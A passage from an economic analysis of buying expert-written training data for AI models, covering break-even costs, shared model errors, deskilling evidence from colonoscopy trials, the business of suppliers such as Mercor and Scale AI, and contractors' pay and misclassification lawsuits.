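If a share *ρ* of what the experts taught needs replacing each year, the owner pays about *ρF* a year for as long as the model is in use. Covering that cost requires a minimum number of tasks every year:

minimum yearly volume = *ρF* / (*c* − *v*)

In the worked example, the teaching cost *F* is $3.04 million and each task saves $97. At XCON's rate of change, updates would cost $1.52 million a year, so the model would have to do about 15,700 tasks a year to cover that cost. An employer with 10,000 tasks a year would lose money even if someone else had paid for the original teaching. If only the expert data needs replacing, and not the engineering and computing, the minimum falls to about 7,900 tasks a year.

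People also have to relearn rules that change, which offsets some of the time spent updating the model. If half of the hospital group's insurance form changed each year, the two hundred clerks would spend about 500 hours learning the new version, while updating the model would take 2,500 hours of expert time. The extra 2,000 hours equal the time saved on 15,000 forms, which is less than four weeks' work.

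US income tax rules, for example, change every year. The Internal Revenue Service adjusts brackets and deductions for inflation, and Congress sometimes changes them again. The standard deduction for a single person was $14,600 for 2024. The agency announced $15,000 for 2025, but a law passed in July 2025 raised it to $15,750. A reference answer written that spring using the $15,000 figure would have been wrong by the end of the summer, and a grader relying on it would have marked correct answers as mistakes.

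A language model can cope with such changes better than XCON could, because it can look up the current figure before each task. In the shareholder case from Mercor's experiments, the trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code before it checked the payments. Unlike a memorised deduction, that habit remains useful after the law changes. It therefore makes sense to have experts teach the method and to leave the figures in documents that the model can read. Somebody still has to update the documents, the reference answers and the rubrics.

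When developers replace the model itself, they can train the new one on the same expert data, but they have to pay for the computing again, as Applied Compute did when it moved from GLM-4.6 to GLM-4.7.

### When each firm works differently

XCON's rules were of little use to anyone who didn't sell Digital's computers, and AT&T's rules were just as specific to the company. Wright and colleagues explain that nobody could work out all of AT&T's rules from the equipment itself, because some existed to suit the marketing department and others to make a product easier to order or cheaper to manufacture. AT&T could reuse its software for several products, but each product needed its own rules.

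Foody made the same distinction in November 2026 between knowing how a task is done and knowing how one company does it. To see how this affects the cost, let *G* be the cost of teaching what all firms have in common, *S* the cost of teaching one firm's own practice, and *n* the number of firms. If the firms share *G* equally, each one breaks even after:

(*G*/*n* + *S*) / (*c* − *v*) tasks

Adding firms makes *G*/*n* very small but doesn't change *S*. The table takes the $3.04 million cost from the worked example and compares a skill that every firm can share with one where a tenth of that cost, $304,000, recurs at every firm.

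| Firms sharing the cost | Break-even per firm if everything is shared | Break-even per firm if $304,000 is specific to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,300 tasks | 31,300 tasks |
| 10 | 3,130 tasks | 5,950 tasks |
| 100 | 313 tasks | 3,420 tasks |
| 1,000 | 31 tasks | 3,160 tasks |

Using the figures in the middle column, an employer with 400 tasks a year, sharing with 999 others, would recover its costs within a month. Using those in the right-hand column, it would need nearly eight years, and much of the teaching would be out of date by then.

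This also weakens Li and colleagues' case for sharing one system across a whole economy. Where firms do the task differently, the share of work worth automating lies between the result for full sharing and the 11% for firms acting alone.

How soon a firm breaks even depends largely on how cheaply it can teach a model its own practice. Foody argues that a company can start from a capable open model and train it further with a fraction of the resources that leading developers need. He sells this service, but his claim is plausible for firms with good manuals and plenty of past work. If *S* fell from $304,000 to $30,000, the employer with 400 tasks a year would break even in about ten months.

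### Errors that the whole system shares

When many people do a task, their mistakes are scattered. When one model does it, the same mistake can occur in every similar case. Imagine a million cases a year in 50 equally common types, handled by people who make independent errors 2% of the time. They average 20,000 errors a year, with a standard deviation of:

√(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140

The yearly total will nearly always fall between 19,700 and 20,300.

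Now suppose that one model handles every case, and that for each type there is a 2% chance that the experts taught it wrongly. The model then gets all 20,000 cases of that type wrong. On average one type in 50 is affected, so the expected number of errors is still 20,000, but the standard deviation is:

20,000 × √(50 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 19,800

There is a 36% chance of no errors, a 37% chance of exactly 20,000, and a 26% chance of 40,000 or more. The errors also affect the same kind of person. If the doctors who taught a model about acidic blood had left out the warning against correcting it too quickly, every patient with that condition could get too large a dose.

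The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because people share mistakes too. Doctors read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. If *r* is the correlation between errors in any two cases of the same type, the standard deviation for people becomes:

140 × √(1 + 19,999*r*)

A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 2,000, which is fourteen times the figure for independent errors but only a tenth of the model's.

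A shared error can also be corrected everywhere at once. Before AT&T had its program, staff copied product information from engineering drawings into paper guides and spreadsheets, which often fell out of date. Afterwards salespeople, engineers and customer service clerks all used the same set of rules, so one correction reached them all. In the example above, if it takes a month to find and fix a wrongly taught type, the average falls from 20,000 errors a year to about 1,700, while people working independently would go on making 20,000.

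Whether a month is realistic depends on the task. A checker who reviews one case in a thousand sees 20 of each type over the year, and all 20 will be wrong if the model learned that type wrongly. A checker who knows the right answer would find that hard to miss, but one who learned from the same mistaken source will approve all 20. Some errors, such as choosing a treatment that causes harm years later, can't be seen at the time. A correction can also affect other skills. Applied Compute's model got slightly worse on a finance test after training that included finance, so a developer has to retest the model after each fix.

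Using several models should limit the damage from any one of them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that pool information, found that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. Its model concerns how people learn, not expert-labelled data, so it supports the point only indirectly. Using several models also offers less protection if their developers buy the same data. Exclusive rights to a training environment cost far more than a shared licence, so a developer that wants to save money may choose the shared licence and end up with a model that makes the same mistakes as its competitors' models.

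### Losing a skill

The person checking a model's work needs to know how to do that work themselves. So does anyone who takes over when the model fails, or who writes new examples when the old ones go out of date. If people lose the skill because they rarely use it, checking, taking over and writing examples all become more expensive or less reliable.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software's introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. All 19 doctors were experienced. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into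 cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study in its search with direct evidence of such a loss. The study's researchers did not assign patients at random, and they compared three months before with three months after in one country. A change in the kinds of patients, a seasonal difference or an existing trend could explain some of the fall. The fall remained after they adjusted for other factors, but its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

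A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, published in June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 without the software, 100 with it, and 100 after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

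| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, but not between patients, and found that neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Among the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a growth were 7% lower at the end, with a range from 24% lower to 12% higher. A modest loss of skill is therefore possible, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds, looks unlikely in these clinics. The evidence is weaker for the inexperienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

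The trial also suggests that people may not learn much from working with AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to keep finding more growths after the software was gone. The inexperienced doctors did improve while they had it, but the gain that seems to remain in the table comes mostly from a change in who did the examinations. The three doctors who had found growths least often at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so their lower rates counted for less in the final average.

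### Where the next experts come from

Some people may never gain the skill, because AI takes over the simple work that beginners used to learn from. Ide (2025, revised June 2026) built an economic model of this problem in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. People in the model spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Experts divide routine work between machines and novices. A novice who works alongside an expert picks up tacit knowledge, practical skill that people cannot fully put into words, and becomes as good as that expert in the next period.

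Growth comes from the best experts passing their skills to several novices each. If every working expert takes on *k* novices, output grows each period by a factor of:

*k*^θ

The exponent θ (theta) is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's numerical example θ is 0.5 and *k* is 1.7, so output grows by about 30% per period. Then machines learn to do more of the routine work and *k* falls to 1.2, which cuts growth to about 10%. After *t* periods, output relative to an economy without the new machines is:

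1.68 × 0.84^*t*

The 1.68 is the immediate gain, a 68% jump in output. Part of it comes from machines being twice as productive as novices at the newly automated work, and the rest comes from the freed novices, who allow more experts to set up in business. The 0.84 is the loss in each later period. These losses cancel the gain after three periods, and after four periods output is 16% lower than it would otherwise have been. If a period lasts ten years, as Ide's discount rate implies, the economy is better off for about thirty years and worse off after that.

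Nobody in the example is unemployed, but the best experts need fewer novices, so more people learn from weaker experts and later pass on weaker skills. Novices would pay for a place with the best experts, but they have no savings, and lenders won't lend against a skill they cannot repossess. Novices can therefore offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable.

Ide points out that the opposite can also happen. If automation lets the best experts run more projects, they may take on more novices in total. New technology can also create new tasks for novices, which in his model speeds up growth. He thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better. One study he cites found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, and another found a 16% relative fall in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI.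 Neither found a similar fall among senior workers. But another study reported gains for younger workers, and one from Denmark found little effect on earnings. None of these studies tracks whom the displaced juniors go on to work for, which Ide's argument depends on.

He also assumes that novices can acquire expert knowledge only by working with the expert, but Mercor's business depends on experts being able to put at least some of that knowledge into examples and rubrics. If a model could learn a top banker's judgement and explain it to every new recruit, automation might spread the best practices faster. The Norwegian trial gives little reason to expect this from software that only marks things on a screen, though a model that explains its reasoning might teach more.

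Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, which everybody shares, and knowledge of the particular case. People who work out a case for themselves also add a little to general knowledge. For example, a doctor who investigates strange symptoms may help the patient and learn something useful to other doctors. If AI gives good advice about each case, people make less effort and contribute less. When the advice is accurate enough and people reduce their effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice is still good.

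More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in this model. According to MIT's summary of the research, the best policy would be a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. That would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, which is a drastic step to base on a theoretical model. A less painful remedy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is to improve how people's knowledge is collected and shared, which always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely. Paying experts to write down their methods could help in this way, but less so if the results stay in one company's private dataset.

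Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences. In real life, older people pass on what they know, and some people enjoy learning things they could look up. Robbins argues that including such people would change the results on whether knowledge collapses. The criticism is reasonable, but overlapping generations alone don't remove the problem. Ide's model includes them, and growth still slows because the older generation takes on fewer students.

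An employer could protect the skill by leaving some of the work to people. In the worked example, giving people 2% of the 500,000 tasks a year would reduce the $48.5 million saving by $970,000. Those 10,000 tasks would take 20,000 hours, enough to keep about ten people in full-time practice, who could also check the model and update its training. But it is hard to get anyone to pay for this, because a firm that trains juniors on work a model could do more cheaply may lose them to a competitor as soon as they become useful.

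## The market for expert data

An AI company that wants a model to review supplier contracts rarely hires the lawyers itself. It describes the skill to a data supplier, which finds and tests lawyers, assigns and checks their work, and pays them. Project Mercury was fairly small, with about a hundred bankers. *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that a single Mercor project can involve more than 5,000 contractors.

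Buyers pay by the hour, by the finished task, by the environment or by the dataset, and the choice affects who loses money when work takes longer than expected. With the 35% margin used in the worked example, a supplier bills about $154 for an hour that earns the expert $100. If a task takes 20 hours instead of the expected 12, a buyer paying by the hour owes $3,080 instead of $1,848. At a fixed price of $2,000 per task, the supplier has $800 left after paying the expert for 12 hours but nothing after paying for 20, so it has a reason to accept a hurried answer.

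With an environment or a ready-made dataset, the supplier often pays for the work in advance and hopes to sell it several times. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of exclusive rights at four to five times that of a shared licence, so a supplier would have to sell four or five shared licences to earn the same amount. If a shared licence costs $400,000, exclusive rights cost $1.6 million to $2 million. A supplier with six likely buyers would earn more from shared licences, while one with three would earn more by selling exclusive rights. The size of the premium suggests that sellers expect only a few serious buyers.

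### The sellers and their revenue

Mercor's main competitors started in different businesses. Scale AI grew by organising large crowds of labellers, and Sacra estimates that it has about 300,000 contractors. Turing started by finding programmers for companies, and Handshake by running a job site for students. Surge AI sells training data and practice tasks to the same developers as Mercor. These companies disclose little about their finances, so most published figures come from leaks, founders or outside estimates.

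Mercor is the best documented of the companies that sell expert data. According to Sacra, investors valued it at $250 million in September 2024, $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion that October. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody wrote that the round included a sale of shares by employees, so not all of the money went to the business. Nvidia was one of the investors and is also a customer. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reports that Mercor helps Nvidia develop its open models.

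Mercor's published revenue figures mix actual sales with run rates. A run rate is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the past year's sales.

| Period | Gross revenue | Kind of figure | Left after paying contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over $450 million | Run rate | $135–180 million |
| All of 2025 | about $361 million | Actual sales | $108–144 million |
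| First half of 2026 | $614 million | Actual sales | $184–246 million |
| June 2026 | over $2 billion | Run rate | $600–800 million |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion | Run rate | $900 million–1.2 billion |

The $614 million figure has the best source. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* took it from Mercor's financial documents and described it as 70% more than the company's revenue in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. The $2 billion figure comes from Foody, who was negotiating with investors at about the same time. *Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网, traces it to his post on X, which said the run rate had doubled in four months. The $3 billion figure is Sacra's estimate.

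Foody's $2 billion figure roughly agrees with the documents. If monthly sales doubled every four months and reached $167 million in June, a twelfth of $2 billion, sales from January to June would total about $677 million, a tenth more than Mercor recorded. But the figure would be badly misleading as a measure of a year's revenue, because twice the first half's sales is only $1.23 billion.

All of these figures are gross, so they include the money Mercor passes on to its experts. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed this out when it relayed TechCrunch's report of the $450 million run rate. Sacra reports that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, which leaves Mercor with the amounts in the last column of the table.

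Mercor's count of expert hours can be used to roughly check that share. The company reported about 2.5 million hours for the second quarter of 2026, and Sacra, using earlier disclosures, puts average pay at just over $85 an hour. Total expert pay would then be about $213 million. If sales grew steadily through the half-year at the pace Foody described, second-quarter sales were about $385 million, and experts received 55% of that. This is a little below Sacra's range, but average pay of $93 an hour would raise it to 60%.

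Mercor still has to pay its staff, computing bills and other costs from what is left after contractors' pay. Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Sacra puts Mercor's profit at $6 million for the first half of 2025. At a $20 billion valuation, investors are paying 6.7 times the $3 billion run rate, but 17 to 22 times what is left after contractors' pay. The second ratio is better for comparing Mercor with a software company, which has no contractors to pay each time a customer uses its product.

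### A few large customers

Makers of general AI models supplied about $559 million, or 91%, of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Information. Other customers supplied $55 million. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

If five customers of equal size accounted for that 91%, losing one would cost Mercor 18% of its sales. A customer that large can demand lower prices and can stop buying when it changes its training plans. In an article on the Australian data company Appen, The Information reports that AI developers have occasionally cut their spending on data, and that Scale missed its revenue and profit targets one year.

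In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other important staff. Some customers reportedly stopped working with Scale that month. They had good reason to worry, because an order for expert data reveals what the buyer is trying to teach its next model. A developer that ordered 2,000 merger tasks from Scale would be telling a company nearly half-owned by Meta, a direct competitor, that it was preparing a model for investment banks.

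SiliconANGLE suggests that some of this business went to Mercor, whose run rate rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million in September. The timing fits, but Mercor was already growing very fast, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from Scale's former customers. Scale remained in business and helped develop the Remote Labor Index, which appeared four months after Meta's investment. Scale also sued Mercor, alleging that Mercor had taken documents about Scale's customer strategy. Sacra reports that Scale later dropped the case for good.

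In 2026, hackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a software tool that connects programs to AI models, and claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data. Sacra reports that Meta paused all work with Mercor while it investigated. By July, Dina (2026) described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost, in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. But Foody's four months of doubling revenue cover most of the period after the breach, so Mercor could keep growing without one of the largest AI developers, at least while demand was rising this quickly.

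### Google and Mechanize

A customer can also hire the people who built its supplier. Mechanize, founded in 2025, makes training environments and tests for AI programmers. In one of its tests, a model has 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console. In April 2026 investors put $9.1 million into the company at a valuation of $500 million.

On 5 August, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding*, which summarises that report, says Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and pay for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Mechanize would remain a separate company and keep ownership of what it had built, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report. Both accounts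 say the terms could still change.

The hiring went ahead. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing a later Business Insider report, says that Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August and that more than ten of the company's engineers had reportedly joined too. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. The article describes the financial terms as public, but the only price it gives is the $1.5 billion discussed in the earlier talks, which may not be what Google paid.

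The same caution applies to the figure of nearly $2 billion that Patel used in his argument with Greenblatt. Patel also gains if people think training environments are valuable, because he is an investor in Mechanize, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

Even at a price of $1.5 billion, Google would be paying about $43 million per person, since Mechanize had about 35 people at the time, as Dina (2026) reports in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*. At $2,000 each, the same money would buy 750,000 practice tasks, about fifteen times the number in Mercor's ready-made collection. Google is unlikely to have wanted only the existing environments, especially as a non-exclusive licence would let Mechanize sell them to OpenAI too. It more plausibly wanted people who know which environments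 to build. This gives some support to Greenblatt's view that good judgement about training matters more than the quantity of data.

Google has made similar deals before. It paid $2.4 billion in licence fees when it hired the leaders of Windsurf, a programming company, in 2025. Such deals attract less attention from competition authorities than buying a whole company, but the people hired can leave. SiliconANGLE notes that Google rehired the researcher Noam Shazeer through a deal with his company, Character, and that he has since left for OpenAI.

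### Why employers keep their records

A bank's servers hold thousands of finished spreadsheets, along with the comments and corrections that led to them, which could show an AI company how bankers work. But Goldman Sachs, to use Foody's example, has little reason to give such records to a company that could use them to automate the work Goldman charges for. According to Sacra, banks, consultancies and law firms won't share their records, so AI developers use Mercor to reach their former employees, and this is central to Mercor's strategy.

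The two sides may fail to agree on a price for the records, because the AI company can hire former employees instead, which limits what it will pay. Suppose a bank earns $200 million a year from one kind of work and thinks that selling its records would put 5% of this at risk. It would want at least $10 million for each year of expected losses. The AI company won't pay that if former bankers can teach the model nearly as well for the $3.04 million in the worked example.

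A bank has less reason to refuse to sell its records if former staff will teach the model anyway, because it will face the same competition whether or not it takes the money. But the records contain clients' secrets, and a bank that sold them could lose far more business than it would have lost to automation. A former employee can teach a general method using an invented project, as Mercor's experts did, without revealing anything about a real client.

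Forethought argues that firms with valuable data could sell it at a high price or keep it and train a private model. Firms are most likely to get a high price for data that former employees can't reproduce, such as a complete record of how 10,000 loans turned out, and much less likely to get one for what thousands of people already know.

Training a private model suits large firms. At the worked example's saving per task, a bank with 100,000 tasks a year would recover the teaching cost in under four months. Bridgewater trained a private model to sort documents. Mercor's website now lists a "data monetization" service for companies, which suggests that it expects at least some employers to sell their data.

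### Judging data before buying it

Buyers struggle to judge a dataset before paying for it, because anyone who has seen the whole dataset could copy it without paying. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Suppliers get around it by showing a sample, but the sample may be a poor guide to the rest.

When Mercor had new experts redo some of its own tasks, it found faults in one in ten. If a set of 1,000 tasks has the same fault rate and the buyer examines 50 of them, the sample will usually contain between one and nine faulty tasks, so the buyer's estimate of the fault rate could be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Examining 400 tasks would narrow the range to about 7–13%, but someone with professional knowledge would have to read them all.

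Even tasks without faults may teach a model nothing useful, if it can already do them or if it learns habits that don't help with other work. The buyer finds this out by training the model on them, which Mechanize estimates can cost more than the tasks themselves. This helps explain why Mercor and Surge publish benchmarks and training experiments. Good results reassure buyers who can't inspect everything, though suppliers choose which results to publish.

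Buyers also depend on the supplier to know who did the work. Sacra cites Forbes reports of manipulated bonus payments at Mercor and suspected North Korean contractors among its experts. Mercor says that it recovered the fraudulent payments and that customers lost no money. A refund would not fix a model already trained on bad examples.

### When competitors get the same data

A developer may spend heavily on teaching its model a skill and find that competitors' models soon have it too, perhaps because they bought the same dataset. Ready-made datasets cost less than commissioned ones because the supplier expects to sell them more than once. A developer that buys one can improve its model but can't expect to stay ahead for long. Exclusive rights prevent the supplier from reselling the same tasks, but the experts who wrote them can still write similar ones for somebody else.

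Data can also be stolen. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that Lapsus$, a group that claimed to have hacked Mercor, allegedly offered the data for $1 million on a non-exclusive basis. That was less than one day's pay for Mercor's contractors, who were then earning over $1.5 million a day in total. The data allegedly totalled 4 terabytes and included video interviews, personal details, source code and other confidential material. Video files are large, so the total size is a poor guide to how much useful training data it contained.

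In distillation, a competitor sends the finished model thousands of requests and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't need access to the original data. In the worked example, 20,000 answers at $12 each would cost $240,000, or about 8% of the original teaching cost. The competitor would still need realistic requests, a way to discard bad answers, and computing power for its own training. Developers usually forbid distillation in their terms of use. They can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but it is harder to hide how a spreadsheet works from the customer who paid for it.

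Open models trail the leading ones by only about four months, and Patel infers from this that distillation is widespread. Four months is long enough to collect answers and train on them, but the short lag has other possible explanations. Developers of open models can also buy expert data, as Reflection AI and Nvidia do from Mercor. Open developers also read the same research papers as the leading companies and hire people from them. If they concentrate on well-known benchmarks, they may lag less on those than on ordinary professional work.

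Experiments with distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, have had mixed results. Kimi K2.6's demonstrations were enough to prepare Surge's office model for reinforcement learning, but the small model in Schröder's Vim experiment remained far behind the larger model whose solutions it learned from. Distillation can transfer part of a skill, but a small model may be unable to learn the rest.

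A fairer test of Patel's inference would use a model that its developer had kept private, because competitors can't distil a model they can't use. If open models caught up with private models as quickly as with public ones, distillation couldn't be the main reason they catch up.

For the buyer of expert data, the length of the lead matters more than the cause. In the worked example, a developer charging $12 a task earns $10 after running costs and recovers its $3.04 million in a little over seven months, at 500,000 tasks a year. If a competitor matches the skill after four months and the price falls to $4, the developer has recovered $1.67 million by then. It now earns $2 a task after running costs, so it needs another sixteen and a half months to recover the rest, even if it keeps every customer. If the price falls to the $2 running cost, it never recovers the rest.

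With at least 912,000 tasks a year, the developer would recover the whole cost before the competitor arrived. Skills that very many customers want are therefore fairly safe investments even with a four-month lead, unlike a specialised skill used 50,000 times a year. Customers benefit from the lower price in both cases, but a developer that expects competitors to copy a specialised skill may decide not to pay for teaching it.

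### Looking for other customers

Because suppliers depend on a few AI developers, they have looked for business elsewhere. Foody's announcement of the $20 billion valuation mostly addresses ordinary companies. Mercor offers to test how well AI agents do a company's work, and then to help the company train an open model to do it better. It has opened offices in New York and London to be closer to these customers.

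In July 2026 Mercor also bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business programs for AI agents to practise on. Mercor has to pay experts for every hour it bills, but it can license a finished copy of an accounting program to many customers and keep most of the money. Dina points out that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before his company bought it, which raises the question of whether Mercor got a good price.

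Ordinary companies will not quickly replace AI developers as Mercor's customers. If a typical project for an ordinary company cost $500,000, Mercor would need about 1,100 of them every six months to match what it earned from AI developers in the first half of 2026. Much of the work would also be specific to one firm, so Mercor couldn't resell it.

Confidentiality may be a harder problem. Foody tells investors and customers that Mercor benefits from working for both AI developers and ordinary companies because "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". He doesn't say that Mercor passes one customer's data to another, and he may mean only that its methods improve. But a bank that has refused to show OpenAI how its staff work will want to know exactly what Mercor learns from it and who benefits.

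Suppliers are also seeking customers in Asia. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office there in 2027 and hopes to win customers that include Chinese model developers. Appen already does a growing share of its business with such developers. Expanding in Asia is a sensible way for suppliers to depend less on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it means that a supplier may soon help those three companies' competitors catch up, using experts and methods that the three companies' orders helped pay for.

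## What experts are paid and who gains from their knowledge

A lawyer who teaches a model to review contracts normally earns an hourly fee, and gets nothing more if the supplier sells the resulting data repeatedly. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle* reports that Mercor's website offered writers $75 to $150. An advert described in *You Could Be Next*, an investigation by The Verge and New York magazine, offers copywriters $45 an hour or more, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*.

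| Work | Hourly pay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | up to $400 | Advertised |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | Advertised |
| Investment banking (Project Mercury) | $150 | Reported |
| Writing | $75–150 | Advertised |
| Software engineering | up to $120 | Advertised |
| Copywriting | from $45 | Advertised |
| All Mercor experts | just over $85 | Average, from Sacra |

Recruiters advertise their best rates, so adverts are poor evidence of what people earn. Mercor's average is about $85 an hour, less than a quarter of the top rate for lawyers. A Mercor contractor quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* expects never to earn as much again, but with that average, the $1,000 rate in the title must be rare.

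Yearly earnings depend even more on how many hours people get. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Mercor pays over 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a half's work at the average rate of $85 an hour, and about $49,000 over a year. Mercor's own count of 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026 implies less. Split among 30,000 people, it is 83 hours each for the quarter, or about $28,000 a year at the same rate. Mercor was growing quickly, which may explain some of the gap. Both figures assume that the same people work all year, and many don't, so the typical contractor probably earns less.

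Contractors also have costs that employees don't. In the United States they pay the employer's share of payroll taxes, up to 7.65% of earnings, and usually get no paid leave or health insurance. Some of their time is also unpaid. An expert who works 20 hours at $85 but spends another five applying, reading instructions and waiting for tasks averages $68 an hour.

### Working conditions

*You Could Be Next*, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese in October 2026, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who make training data. Most asked for false names because they feared retaliation. Katya, who had lost her work in content marketing to ChatGPT, joined a Mercor project writing ideal answers and rubrics, and enjoyed it. The project stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the work for that client was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.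 A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to invent questions the model would get wrong in the same amount of time.

Almost everyone the reporter spoke to described growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. On one project, the time allowed for a task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. At $50 an hour, that would cut the pay for a task from $400 to $175. The retail specialist who described this switched off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots to help her write the task, which the software is meant to prevent.

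Mercor's contractors install a program called Insightful, which records what they do on their computers. A screenwriter called Chris said the program timed him to the second, and that Mercor could deduct time it counted as unproductive. He began switching it off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when he ran over the time limit. Data companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to catch people using AI. Both aims are legitimate, but the records are still inaccurate if contractors hide some of their hours to keep their jobs.

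Thirty interviews can't show how common these experiences are among 30,000 contractors, and unhappy people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But other accounts are similar. Human Resources Director describes a biology professor, Amanda Brown, who found the pay from Mercor and Handshake attractive until the hours grew and the deadlines tightened. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, in VnExpress, reports that contractors on Musen, a Mercor project analysing videos for Meta's platforms, expected work until December and then had their hours cut, which one of them called "all very sudden".

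Work can also end because the teaching has succeeded. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech therapist who trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor, said the model needed her corrections for only about a week. She now works in sales. Her experience doesn't mean that overall demand for experts is falling. Foody, who has an obvious interest in promising growth, told Advisor Perspectives that he plans to increase the number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude would mean 3 million people. Even if he succeeds, an individual expert may have to keep finding new things to teach.

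### Contractors or employees

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that the suppliers control this work so closely that the people doing it are really employees. Steve McKinney's case against Scale AI, brought in December 2024, has advanced furthest. He alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of contributors' computers, reduced their pay when tasks took longer than it estimated, and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice.

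King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains the California law behind the case. A worker counts as an employee unless the company proves three things: the worker is free from its control, the work lies outside its usual business, and the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. The second would be hard to prove for a company whose business is making training data. King & Siegel represents employees and is looking for similar clients, so it has a reason to make such claims sound strong.

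Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle. A San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. If 10,000 people shared the money equally, each would get $1,250 before legal fees. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether Scale's contributors were employees.

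The claims against Mercor are potentially larger. A proposed class action filed in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026 alleges that the company wrongly treated more than 30,000 workers as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). On pay of $4 million a day, the employer's share of payroll taxes would be up to $112 million a year if every contractor were an American employee, but less in practice because some live elsewhere.

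In the latest publicly reported step, Mercor asked the judge in June to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*), where a private adjudicator usually decides disputes for one worker at a time. This matters because few lawyers would take a case worth $2,000, while 30,000 such claims brought together would be worth $60 million.

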